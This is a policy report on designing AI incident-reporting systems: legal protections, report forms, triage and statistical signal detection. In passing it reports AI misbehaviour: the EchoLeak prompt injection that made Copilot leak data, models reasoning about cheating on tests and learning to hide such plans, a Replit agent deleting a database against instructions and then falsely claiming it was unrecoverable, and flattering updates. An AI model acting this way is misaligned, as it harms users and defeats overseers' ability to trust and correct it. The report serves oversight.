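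On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had also received demands. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

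CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC opened its investigation in the summer. The task force did not yet exist, so the demands were not a punishment for obeying it. The FTC also has a legitimate reason to investigate, since a company that advertised its products as safe while knowing otherwise may have deceived its customers. But a third developer watching these events would learn that one of the officials asking companies for candour also runs an agency that can sue them.

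A candid report may explain what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards were inadequate. Hoefer points out that these facts are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to engineers elsewhere.

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that reporting could invite litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, argues that a well-designed system lowers the legal risk, because a company that learned from reports and made improvements can document that it took care. Jeanmarie is probably right about a company that fixed the fault promptly. But if a company knew about the fault for months and did nothing, its reports would be evidence against it, and those reports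 might be the most instructive ones.

### Four ways to protect a report

A programme can protect reporters by deleting names from reports (de-identification), keeping reports secret (confidentiality), barring their use as evidence in court, or waiving penalties (a safe harbour). Critics object that each of these protections can shield wrongdoing. The usual response is to limit the protection, as the FAA does.

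| Protection | How it could shield wrongdoing | Limit that answers the objection |
|---|---|---|
| De-identification | One careless company looks like several different ones | The host keeps a sealed code for each company, so that it can spot repeats |
| Confidentiality | Customers go on using a dangerous product | The company must tell the people affected, and the host names the product after severe harm |
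| Bar on use in court | Victims lose the clearest account of what happened | The bar covers the report but not the company's original records |
| Safe harbour | A company confesses to escape a fine | It excludes deliberate acts, crimes, severe harm, late reports and repeat violations |

A hypothetical case shows how differently they work. A developer finds in June that its scheduling agent has exposed the records of 300 clinic patients. It sends the hub a frank report, disclosing that an engineer warned about the fault in March and that managers postponed the repair.

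Deleting the developer's name may do little to hide its identity, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and a good description of the agent might identify its maker. ASRS can hide one pilot among a great many, and it replaces airport names with "ZZZ". De-identification would work much better for the thousands of businesses that only use AI. Another drawback is that investigators can't go back to an anonymous source with questions.

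In a confidential system, the hub knows the reporter's name but withholds it. Unless a statute protects the name, the hub may have to reveal it when a court or another agency demands the report.

A bar on use would stop the patients' lawyers from showing the report to a jury, but they could still demand the engineer's email from March and question the managers. The FTC could do the same, since its subpoenas asked the companies for their own documents. A bar on use therefore protects a company less than it may hope and takes less away from victims than critics fear. The law must state that sending a document to the hub doesn't protect the original. Otherwise a company could shield its whole archive by sending it in.

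A safe harbour on the FAA's terms would not help this developer. Its managers had known about the fault for three months, so the violation was no longer inadvertent and the ten days for reporting it had passed. A developer that discovered the leak on Monday and reported it on Thursday might escape a fine, but it would still have to compensate the patients.

Voluntary reports of near misses are best kept confidential and barred from use against the reporter, because no victim needs them as evidence. The case for protection is much weaker for reports of severe harm. The law already compels those reports, so the programme does not need to offer immunity to get them, although a company may write them less frankly without it.

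The White House task force only advised agencies to limit regulatory liability, and a later administration can withdraw that advice. The FAA's restriction on using ASRS reports is much easier for a pilot to rely on because it is in a federal regulation.

### Employees and outside researchers

An employee who reports on their own company needs different protection from a company that reports on itself. The company risks lawsuits and fines, while the employee risks losing their job. Wei and Heim cite research in which fear of being identified was a main reason individuals did not report, and the fear persisted even in anonymous systems. This fear is reasonable on a small AI safety team, because a description of one experiment may identify the two people who ran it.

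Croxton and colleagues want to ban retaliation and contracts that stop employees from speaking. They wrote after press reports that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from criticising the company. Their suggested model was SB 1047, a California bill that would have barred employers from preventing or punishing disclosures to the government. The governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which California passed the following year, has narrower protections, which cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and apply to catastrophic dangers and violations of the law. An engineer on another team who noticed that a chatbot was defrauding pensioners would have to rely on general employment law.

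A hub should accept reports from any employee or contractor, keep the reporter's name from the employer and void any contract that forbids such reports. It should also treat these reports as grounds for an investigation. Croxton and colleagues would shield organisations from retribution if they volunteer information, but not if a whistleblower exposes them. A company might then try to file its own report as soon as it suspected that an employee was about to, so the safe harbour should not cover reports a company makes after an employee's warning has reached it or the hub.

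Employees can also abuse these protections, for example by inventing a danger after a bad performance review. Protecting only employees who reasonably believe their reports are true deals with most such cases without requiring them to provide proof.

Outside researchers also risk a lawsuit from the company whose product they tested. In July 2026 CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published guidance on how companies should work with people who find security flaws. It includes safe-harbour language, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). An AI developer could adopt similar language to cover tests for harmful behaviour as well as security flaws. A promise not to sue binds only the developer that makes it, so a researcher who finds the same fault in models from five developers needs a promise from each.

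### What the public should be able to see

NASA and CERT/CC choose what to publish based on what their readers need. A pilot can learn from a colleague's mistake without knowing which airline employed the colleague, so NASA publishes selected reports without names. People have searched these reports more than 420,000 times since 2006. CERT/CC names the product because people who own an insecure router need to know that theirs is affected.

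AI reports need both treatments. After a severe harm, the public record should name the product and version and describe the harm and any fix, without identifying the victim. For a near miss that a company volunteered, a description of the fault is usually enough. Croxton and colleagues would let government agencies see sensitive technical details that the public can't. Approved researchers could see the full sequence of events but not private conversations. The host should withhold instructions that would help someone repeat an attack, but only until a fix is available or a set period has passed, so that a slow company can't keep the fault secret indefinitely.

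Honest companies can benefit from publication. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for the harm done by the least responsible one. A voluntary AI hub can't publish a rate comparable to aviation's accidents per mile flown because, as NASA warns about its own system, voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens. The hub should not rank companies by the number of reports they file, because the company with the most may simply be the most candid. Companies should get a short period to correct factual errors before publication, but they should not be able to veto it.

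## Get reports that are good enough to use

Even a trusted host with legal powers can end up with thousands of reports that nobody can learn from. A usable report lets an analyst tell which event it describes, identify the system and its version, reconstruct what happened in order, and recognise other reports of the same event. Recognising other reports depends on the first three, because an analyst can't confidently match two reports that lack both a date and a product name. A report can be usable even if the reporter doesn't know the cause.

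### What the FDA's reports on AI devices leave out

Medicine provides the best evidence of how often reports fall short. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices to the reports in MAUDE, the agency's device database. The dataset contains 823 devices and 943 reports, from 2010 to 2023. The abstract's figure of about 950 devices is the number the FDA had authorised by August 2024.

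| Field | Missing in reports on AI devices | Missing in device reports generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts in the paper add up to 65%. Both are well above the figure for devices generally.

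Completed fields could also mislead. MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Both deaths in the sample involved users of a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor, and neither report linked the death to the monitor. One "injury" involved a patient whose HeartFlow heart analysis came back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a scan showed that the result was wrong. HeartFlow traced the error to one of its analysts, not to the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label for this case. The report was still useful because the patient did get a wrong result, but MAUDE doesn't track analysts' errors.

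The study also shows why a host shouldn't rank products by their number of reports. The DarioHealth monitor and a machine that identifies microbes account for 594 of the 943 reports, but many of the reports about the monitor describe user mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

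Asking for the missing details later often failed. One DarioHealth user refused to help the company troubleshoot, and another report records several attempts to reach a user who never replied. This is a good reason to collect as much as possible while the person is still filling in the form.

As with the biased hiring tool, some faults show up only across many cases. If a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease and only 30 have it, the device is clearly miscalibrated, but no individual doctor would have seen enough cases to report it.

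Babic and colleagues conclude that the existing system is not enough to assess the safety and effectiveness of AI devices. They suggest that manufacturers report every three months on any significant change to a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it. They also suggest labels, like those on food, that describe the patients the manufacturer tested the device on.

Even finding the relevant reports is hard. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* had to search MAUDE by manufacturer and device name, then convert the FDA's problem codes into 27 international categories, one of which covers faults in both ordinary software and AI. A new database should have a separate field for the AI component.

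### The form, field by field

Designers of a new form can choose from several models. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's 29 criteria, selected from 88 in four existing frameworks. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) describes the components that CSET recommends for mandatory reports. Sidhu and colleagues compare both with the European Commission's templates and add their own.

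| | OECD | European Commission | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | First known occurrence | Start, end and detection | First and last known events |
| System | Name, version, developer, level of autonomy, interaction with other AI systems | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | Documents describing the system, the model and its training data |
| Cause | A list including direct cause, overreliance, misuse and human error, with room for detail on data and models | At first, only what went wrong and the likely cause | Technical factors, recorded separately from others such as misuse or weak governance |
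| Impact | Severity, type of harm, amount of harm and a wide range of affected groups | Type and severity of harm, mainly to users | Seven severity factors, including duration, number of people exposed and whether the harm can be undone |

The Commission's form has the most useful set of dates, but it doesn't define them formally. Its "end date" could mean the day the harm stopped or the day somebody fixed the system. A form should have separate fields for when the event began, when someone noticed it, when the harm stopped and when the fix arrived. A form with only one date would not have shown that Anthropic took two months to find the false murder tip.

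Sidhu and colleagues would let reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. This is much better than a blank, which may only mean the reporter skipped the question. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) similarly labels missing information in each of its 487 records of events involving AI agents. Each record also has a permanent identifier, and a second person checked every one.

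**System details.** Only seven of the OECD's criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI was related to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A reporter can therefore meet the OECD's minimum without giving a date or naming the product, but must grade the severity on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster". Countries should make more fields mandatory. The OECD expects some to do so and presents its framework as a common base.

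The template by Sidhu and colleagues requires the model's name and version and offers no "unknown" box, although many users know only the name of the app. A public form should require the app's name and leave the app's operator to supply the model version. The documents CSET wants are useful to investigators, but a link is enough when the developer has already published them.

**Cause.** Members of the public should describe what the system did and leave others to determine the cause. In their template's description field, Sidhu and colleagues instruct reporters to describe observable behaviour and avoid explanations. The OECD's mandatory question about how the AI was related to the incident is reasonable for a company, but a user can only guess whether a wrong answer came from a bad model or a missing document.

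**Impact.** Reporters can usually say whether someone needed medical treatment, how much money they lost and whether they got it back. The host should use these facts to assign severity, because people judge the same harm differently. The host will have to create its own severity scale, since Dixon and Frase leave that to later work.

CSET's full list would be too long for most volunteers. Dixon and Frase acknowledge this and suggest a shorter public form that covers the event, the AI system and the circumstances. The earlier *AI Incident Collection* (Frase and Dixon) calls for both structured and unstructured data. Menu answers are easier to count, but only free text can capture a kind of failure that the form's designer didn't foresee.

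### A short notice first, a fuller account later

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. If the law had required OpenAI to report a root cause within two days, the company could only have guessed.

Staged reporting avoids this. The Commission's template requires little information about causes at first and leaves the definitive answer to a final report. Sidhu and colleagues would limit the first notice to the system, how people were using it, the main type of harm, its approximate size and the suspected cause. The host then gives the incident a number, which the developer uses on every later report.

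The developer may never send the fuller account, or may quietly replace the first version with a more flattering one. The host should set a date for the next report when it acknowledges the first, and keep every version. Anthropic's July and September accounts of the summer's break-ins are both useful because comparing them shows what the company had misunderstood.

A member of the public needs only the first stage. After that, the app's operator and the developer should provide most of the detail.

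### What investigators need when an agent fails

An AI agent can read a web page, misunderstand it, log in to another service and make a payment before anyone looks at the screen. A description of the final harm leaves out most of this. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the possible causes into three groups:

- system factors, such as flawed training data or faults in the software that connects the model to its tools;
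- contextual factors, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page containing malicious instructions;
- cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a good plan incorrectly.

The last group describes behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent thinks like a person. One incident can involve all three groups. Ezell and colleagues work out which evidence would help tell them apart, and which of it belongs in the report or in the developer's files.

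| Evidence | Put in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted extract | Full prompts, everything the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each |
| System | Exact model and system version, settings and links to public documents | Records of recent changes, training details and, in severe cases, access to the same model and code |
| Tools | Name, version, what the agent could do with each tool and whether it needed a login | Every attempted action, the response, how the agent got access and any errors |

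The version information in a report has to cover more than the model. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A report that listed only the model's version would not have recorded the change.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why investigators need logs. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request or had recognised it as malicious and followed it anyway. These two failures may need different fixes. To tell which occurred,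 investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's output and its reasoning trace (the text a model generates as it works towards an answer or action).

Reasoning traces can be very revealing. OpenAI researchers found models writing about how to cheat on a test before cheating. But a trace doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision, and training that penalises a model for writing about such plans can teach it to hide them. Investigators should check the trace against the actions in the tool logs.

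This evidence can contain medical details, passwords and other people's emails. The safest arrangement is for the company to keep the full log and send the host only a redacted extract. The company would also send a digital fingerprint of the full log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. If the case is serious, investigators can demand the original and check it against the code. The fingerprint can't reveal changes the company made before creating it.

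The company also has to keep the log long enough. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. A user who complained after six weeks might find the evidence gone. Filing a report should immediately stop the automatic deletion of the relevant log. This won't help customers whose contracts forbid any storage, so developers should be reluctant to offer such contracts for agents that can move money or control important equipment.

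Users should see exactly what they are about to send and be able to remove parts of it. They can't consent on behalf of the people whose emails the agent read, so the software should remove those messages unless an investigator specifically needs them. Redaction is imperfect, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered personal information from supposedly anonymised data. The host should therefore limit who can open an extract, record each time someone does, and delete it once investigators no longer need it for the case.

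These precautions sometimes remove the detail that would have explained the failure. The amount of evidence collected should therefore depend on the harm. For a duplicate purchase, the payment tool's record may be enough, while a death justifies access to the whole log under strict supervision.

### From the button to the analyst

**AI products should include a button for reporting problems.** People are most likely to report a problem, and to remember it correctly, while it is still on the screen. OpenAI's feedback system already lets users include a conversation's identification number, which the company can use to find the log. The button should also offer to send a copy of the report directly to the host, so that the company doesn't decide what the host hears about. People who never used the product, such as the owner of a website that somebody else's agent attacked, need a public web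 page where they can report problems.

The software automatically fills in the app, the model version, the time, the session number, and the tools and permissions in use, so the user only has to describe what happened and what harm followed.

**Spam and forgery checks.** The host sends the session number to the operator, which checks whether the session exists and whether the extract matches its own log. A screenshot is weaker evidence because anyone can edit one.

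**Duplicates.** *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tests software that matches new reports to existing entries in the AI Incident Database. The software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks existing incidents by their similarity to the new report. The researchers used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents and kept 475 for the final test.

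| Method | Correct incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| Standard keyword search | 58.4% |
| Best meaning-based model, titles only | 77.2% |
| Best meaning-based model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% |

The experiments ran on a single computer with a consumer graphics card, so cost is no obstacle. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the result doesn't show whether the software can recognise a new incident, which is the more important task for a warning system. The database also consists largely of news articles, which usually name the company and explain what happened. A complaint without those details, such as "It lied to me and I lost money", would be much harder to match.

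Wrongly matching two reports is also worse than missing a duplicate. If the host misses a duplicate, an analyst wastes some time, but if it files a new fault under an old one, the new fault may go uninvestigated. So the software should suggest matches and an analyst should confirm them.

**Triage.** The form should first ask whether anyone is in danger now. If so, a person should look at the report immediately, before any other checks. The remaining reports need sorting by credibility, severity and urgency.

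Rules for deciding which incidents to escalate can fail in ways their designers don't expect. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria on ten real and constructed incidents, ranging from cyberattacks to psychological harm. They linked systematic under-detection to the design of the rules, and found that the criteria depend on supporting infrastructure, starting with definitions. For instance, analysts can't consistently apply a rule to escalate "loss of control" if they define the term differently.

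Language models can help with this sorting, but a host needs to know how often they make mistakes on its own reports. Russo and colleagues leave language models to future work. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Simon Mylius in which language models suggested possible causes from incident reports, but that doesn't show how often they would make mistakes in triage.

A host can measure how often the model misses severe reports by having two analysts independently label several hundred old reports and comparing the model's labels with theirs. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because if 10 of 500 reports are severe, a model that labels every report minor is 98% accurate but misses all 10. The host should also add more severe cases to the test, because with only ten, a single mistake changes the miss rate by ten percentage points. Until the model performs well on this test,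 it should be able to move a report up the queue but not close it.

**The software can ask for more detail while the user is still there.** It can choose two or three questions based on what the report is missing. If the report mentions a payment, the software can ask for the amount and whether the money was recovered. An analyst should contact the user later only if the answer could change the decision.

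### Machine-written reports, campaigns and confessions

Software maintainers have already faced floods of machine-written reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data that used to pay people who found security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were worthless AI-generated text, and that only about 5% of all submissions described real flaws. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Yet in 2025 it also fixed dozens of bugs that another researcher had found with AI tools. The maintainers therefore had to judge a report by whether the flaw was real, regardless of whether a machine wrote it.

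Software that detects machine-written text can also reject reports from honest people. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays by non-native English speakers and found that, on average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). Newer detectors may do better, but even an accurate one would flag honest people who use AI to write a complaint, as many now do, especially in a second language.

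| Check | What it can stop | Genuine reports it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm an email address or phone number | Simple bots | Frightened employees who don't want to leave a trace |
| Match the report to a session log | Invented conversations | Deleted chats, bystanders, and models running on someone's own computer |
| Limit the number of reports per person | One person flooding the system | A hospital or school that reports for many people |
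| Group texts with similar wording | Coordinated campaigns | Real victims of the same fault, if the host discards the whole group |
| Detect machine-written text | Some generated spam | People who needed help with writing |
| Reproduce the failure | Claims with no substance | Faults that occur rarely or disappeared after an update |

Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a month and 1,000 are genuine. A filter that removes 95% of the false reports and 5% of the genuine ones would leave analysts with 1,400 reports to read, of which 950 are genuine. Losing the other 50 genuine reports may be acceptable if they are a random selection, but not if most come from people who write poor English, because the host would then miss harms that mainly affect them.

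The host can find out whether genuine reports are being rejected by reading a sample of the rejects. In this example, it would have to read about 1,000 of the 8,600 rejects to find six genuine ones, so a few dozen would be too few. It would be better to move reports that fail a check down the queue instead of deleting them, and to have a person look at every claim of severe harm.

Coordinated false reports are harder to recognise. A competitor, an investor betting against the company or a political group could organise hundreds of them. They would probably arrive within hours of each other and use similar words, but so would honest complaints after a bad update. Session logs are the best way to tell the two apart. If there are no logs, the host should group the reports in one record, mark them as unverified and leave them out of its public figures until it has independent evidence.

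A conversation with the reporter can expose a false report that the form let through. James Laidler, an American doctor, once reported to VAERS, the US vaccine database, that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, but staff later contacted Laidler and removed it with his permission.

Honest reporters can also be wrong, particularly when they ask the AI why it failed. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, despite instructions not to change anything. The agent wrote that it had panicked and that the data couldn't be restored, but the restore function worked when Lemkin tried it. The agent's explanation for the deletion deserves no more trust than its claim about restoring the data.

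When a user makes an angry accusation, a model will often write a plausible confession, whether or not it has any record of what happened. The form should therefore have one box for what the system did and another for the reasons the model gave. Analysts should not copy those reasons into the field for the cause, because they are evidence only of what the model wrote.

### One poor report, step by step

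Suppose someone using the assistant in a budgeting app presses the button and types, "It paid my rent TWICE and then admitted it did it on purpose. Fix this." This report leaves out the product, date and amount, and its only explanation for the double payment comes from the model.

| Step | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Automatic capture | The app, the model version and the time, 9.14 a.m. on 3 March. The assistant could pay up to $2,000 without asking. Its first payment request got no reply, so it sent another, and both went through |
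| Forgery check | The operator confirms that the session exists and that the extract matches its log |
| Duplicate matching | Six similar complaints from users of two apps. The apps use different models but the same payment connector, the software that passes payments to banks |
| Triage | High priority, because the fault is still active and more rent is due on 1 April |
| Request for more detail | The user wanted one payment of $1,200. The landlord returned the extra money after four days, but the bank charged $35 for an overdraft |
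| Fuller account from the connector's maker | The connector did not check for repeated requests. The maker fixed it on 9 March and found 212 double payments in its logs |

The finished record describes one fault with seven reports and 212 known occurrences. It lists the cause as a missing check in the connector and adds that both assistants repeated payments without finding out whether the original had gone through. The "admission" stays in the record as something the model wrote after the user accused it. The log shows that the second payment followed a request that got no reply, but it can't show what the model intended.

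The field for tools made the biggest difference. If the form had recorded only the model, the host would probably have opened two separate cases, and two developers would have searched their models for a fault in somebody else's software.

If the user had gone to the public web page instead, the host would have had little more than the name of the app to start with. The operator could still have found the session from the date and the amount of the rent, so those are the two details to ask for first. If the user had been running an open model at home, there might have been no operator to ask, and the bank's record of the two payments would have been the best evidence.

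## Find patterns in the reports and search for what goes unreported

An analyst could match the seven double-payment complaints by hand. A host that receives thousands of reports a month about dozens of models needs a calculation that picks out the few combinations of product and harm worth an analyst's time. Drug regulators have used such calculations for decades. One of the simplest is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the share of a product's reports that describe a particular harm with the same share for all other products:

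PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

- *a* is the number of reports about the product that describe the harm;
- *b* is the number of reports about the product that describe anything else;
- *c* is the number of reports about all other products that describe the harm;
- *d* is the number of reports about all other products that describe anything else.

A PRR of 1 means the harm makes up the same share of this product's reports as of other products' reports. Evans, Waller and Davis, who popularised the method in 2001, counted a drug and a reaction as a signal if the PRR was at least 2, there were at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic was at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The FDA uses a related method that pulls the ratio towards 1 when there are few reports, because a high ratio may then be a coincidence. For example, two reports give a ratio of 10 if only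 0.2 were expected by chance.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) requires only the reports, so a new host could calculate it in its first months, though it can flag the wrong product.

### An alarm that reverses

The numbers in this example are invented. Model X has 2,000 reports, and 40 of them say it deleted somebody's files. All other models together have 20,000 reports, 100 of them about deleted files. So *a* is 40, *b* is 1,960, *c* is 100 and *d* is 19,900. Deleted files make up 2% of X's reports and 0.5% of the others', which gives a PRR of 4. Chi-squared is about 65, far above the threshold, so X has a strong signal.

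Now suppose the developers disclose how much people used the models. Customers ran X for 400 million agent-hours (one agent working for one hour) and the other models for 600 million. X then has 0.10 file-deletion reports per million agent-hours and the others have 0.17, so X looks safer.

Both calculations are correct. X's users file few reports of any kind, 5 per million hours compared with 33 for the other models, so reports of deleted files make up a large share of a small total. X's rate of deletion reports is 0.6 times the others' rate, and its rate of all reports is 0.15 times theirs. Dividing 0.6 by 0.15 gives the PRR of 4. A product with few other faults can therefore get a high PRR for a fault that is rarer than average.

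The opposite error is also possible. If a bad update to X brings in 10,000 complaints about flattery, reports of deleted files fall to 0.33% of X's total and the PRR drops to 0.67, even though X deletes as many files as before.

Knowing the total hours isn't enough either. Suppose agents had permission to delete files during only 100 million of X's hours but 500 million of the others'. Suppose also that X's users report 20% of deletions, while other users report 5%.

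| What the analyst divides by | Model X | Other models | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 2% | 0.5% | X |
| All agent-hours, in millions | 0.10 | 0.17 | The others |
| Hours with permission to delete, in millions | 0.40 | 0.20 | X |
| The same hours, after correcting for unreported deletions | 2.0 | 4.0 | The others |

When a product has a high PRR, the host should ask for usage data and read the individual reports before it warns anyone about the product, because each new fact reverses the answer.

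Only developers and the companies that run AI apps have most of these figures. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) notes that reliable usage data for products based on language models are scarce. A host could require large developers to submit monthly agent-hours for each model version, broken down by what the agents had permission to do. The host would need to define an agent-hour carefully, or a developer could lower its incident rate by counting idle hours.

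Developers will often regard these figures as trade secrets. The host can keep them confidential, but if it publishes an exact rate next to a count, anyone can work them out by dividing the count by the rate. The host would therefore have to round the rates or say only that one rate is clearly higher than another. For open models running on people's own computers, nobody knows the hours of use, and the number of downloads is a poor substitute.

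### How much goes unreported

In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports of drug reactions with a fuller count. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, but the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At those rates, 100 reports could represent between about 560 and 5,000 reactions, so multiplying every count by 17, as the median implies, would not be a reliable correction.

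Reporting rates also vary within a single system. Miller and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the vaccine database VAERS received reports of 13% to 76% of cases of anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), depending on the vaccine. A comparison of two vaccines based only on these reports could be off by a factor of nearly six.

An AI host could sometimes measure its reporting rate much more easily. In the invented double-payment case, the connector's maker found 212 double payments in its logs, and seven users complained, so about 3% of the events led to a report. If the host repeated this comparison for every fault that appears in the logs, it would learn which harms and users its form misses.

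Where there are no logs, the overlap between two sources gives a rough estimate of the total number of cases. Suppose users report 200 cases of a fault to the host, a search of public posts finds 150, and 10 cases appear in both. The host received one in 15 of the publicly posted cases. If it received the same share of all cases, there were about 3,000. The true number is probably higher, because people who post complaints are also more likely to fill in a form.

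Publicity can distort the counts much more than any of this. In New Zealand, the authorities received 14 reports of side effects from Eltroxin, a thyroid drug, in about 30 years. In 2007 the manufacturer changed the tablets but kept the same active ingredient. After that change and press coverage of patients' complaints, more than 1,400 reports arrived in 18 months, according to Faasse, Cundy and Petrie in the *BMJ*.

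AI harms also get uneven attention. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji et al., 2025) compares two problems with ChatGPT from spring 2025. An excessively flattering GPT-4o update affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. Complaints spread on X, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. On Reddit, people described severe mental health crises in which long conversations with ChatGPT appeared to have fed spiritual delusions. These crises were far more serious for the people involved, but OpenAI took no comparable public action. This problem was also harder to fix, and the paper suggests that likes and reposts on X had shown how many people shared the complaint about flattery, while the Reddit threads read as separate personal stories.

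A host can reduce the effect of publicity by charting events by the date they happened as well as the date they were reported. A news story often prompts people to report old cases, so a jump in reports without a jump in recent events suggests that awareness has changed. The host also needs to know who has heard of the reporting form. If software engineers all know about it and pensioners don't, the database will contain many reports of deleted files and few of drained savings accounts, regardless of how often each occurs.

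### Turn complaints into evidence about a system

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences with it. The host combines the reports over time to evaluate that system, and certain results lead to action. The AI Incident Database instead collects notable incidents from across the industry.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which has to respond, but it doesn't combine complaints to look for patterns. Outside researchers have found worrying patterns in them, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted. Officials using VAERS, by contrast, watch for reactions that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine and then investigate.

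An analyst who checks incoming reports every day for an unusual pattern will eventually see one by chance. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that remain valid when reports are checked continually. Analysts can use them to look for groups of people who suffer more than their share of a harm.

Suppose young men are 10% of a product's users, and the host wants an alarm if they file more than 20% of the reports, twice their share of users. The researchers' preferred version of the test works like a series of bets. The host starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from a young man, at odds that would be fair if young men filed exactly 20% of reports. If the host stakes 10% of the pot each time, the pot grows by 40% when a young man files the report and shrinks by 10% when someone else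 does. If young men file exactly 20% of reports, gains and losses cancel out on average, and the pot is unlikely ever to become large. If they file half the reports, the pot passes $290 after about 50 reports.

The $290 threshold is the number of groups (29) divided by the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm (10%). That limit holds no matter how often the host checks. The real test also adjusts its stakes based on the reports so far.

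A false alarm here means wrongly concluding that a group is overrepresented among the reports. To conclude that the group suffers more harm, the host has to assume something about how readily the group reports it. Suppose the test shows that a group files at least 1.75 times its share. If the host is confident that the group is at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a harm it suffers, then the group's true risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If the group might be twice as likely to report, the host can no longer conclude that its risk is above average.

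The test also requires the host to know each group's share of users. Its basic version assumes that reports are independent of each other and follow a stable pattern, though the researchers say other versions can relax the independence assumption. A news story aimed at one group, or an organised campaign, would still make the result hard to interpret.

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and replayed the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. With the threshold set at twice the expected share, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. A faster test, whose guarantee is only approximate, flagged the young men on 22 February, after 34 reports. Later studies confirmed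 that young men were at the greatest risk.

The result is impressive, but the researchers knew to look for myocarditis, which doctors had first noticed in individual patients. They also had to estimate how many people in each group were vaccinated, because the official data gave age and sex separately.

The second trial used 2019 data on 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large American lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. Nobody had filed complaints, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about who would complain.

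| Alarm threshold | Average reports before the betting test's first alarm | How often the first group flagged suffered the harm, compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the expected share | 403 to 638 | 1.65 to 1.70 times |
| 1.8 times the expected share | 4,629 to 16,425 | 1.76 to 1.98 times |

The faster test was less reliable here. In one simulation, where applicants in poor financial health complained most, the groups it flagged first averaged only 1.05 times the normal risk. A host should therefore expect to wait longer for a reliable alarm, especially if the affected group is small, and a rare harm may never produce 16,000 reports.

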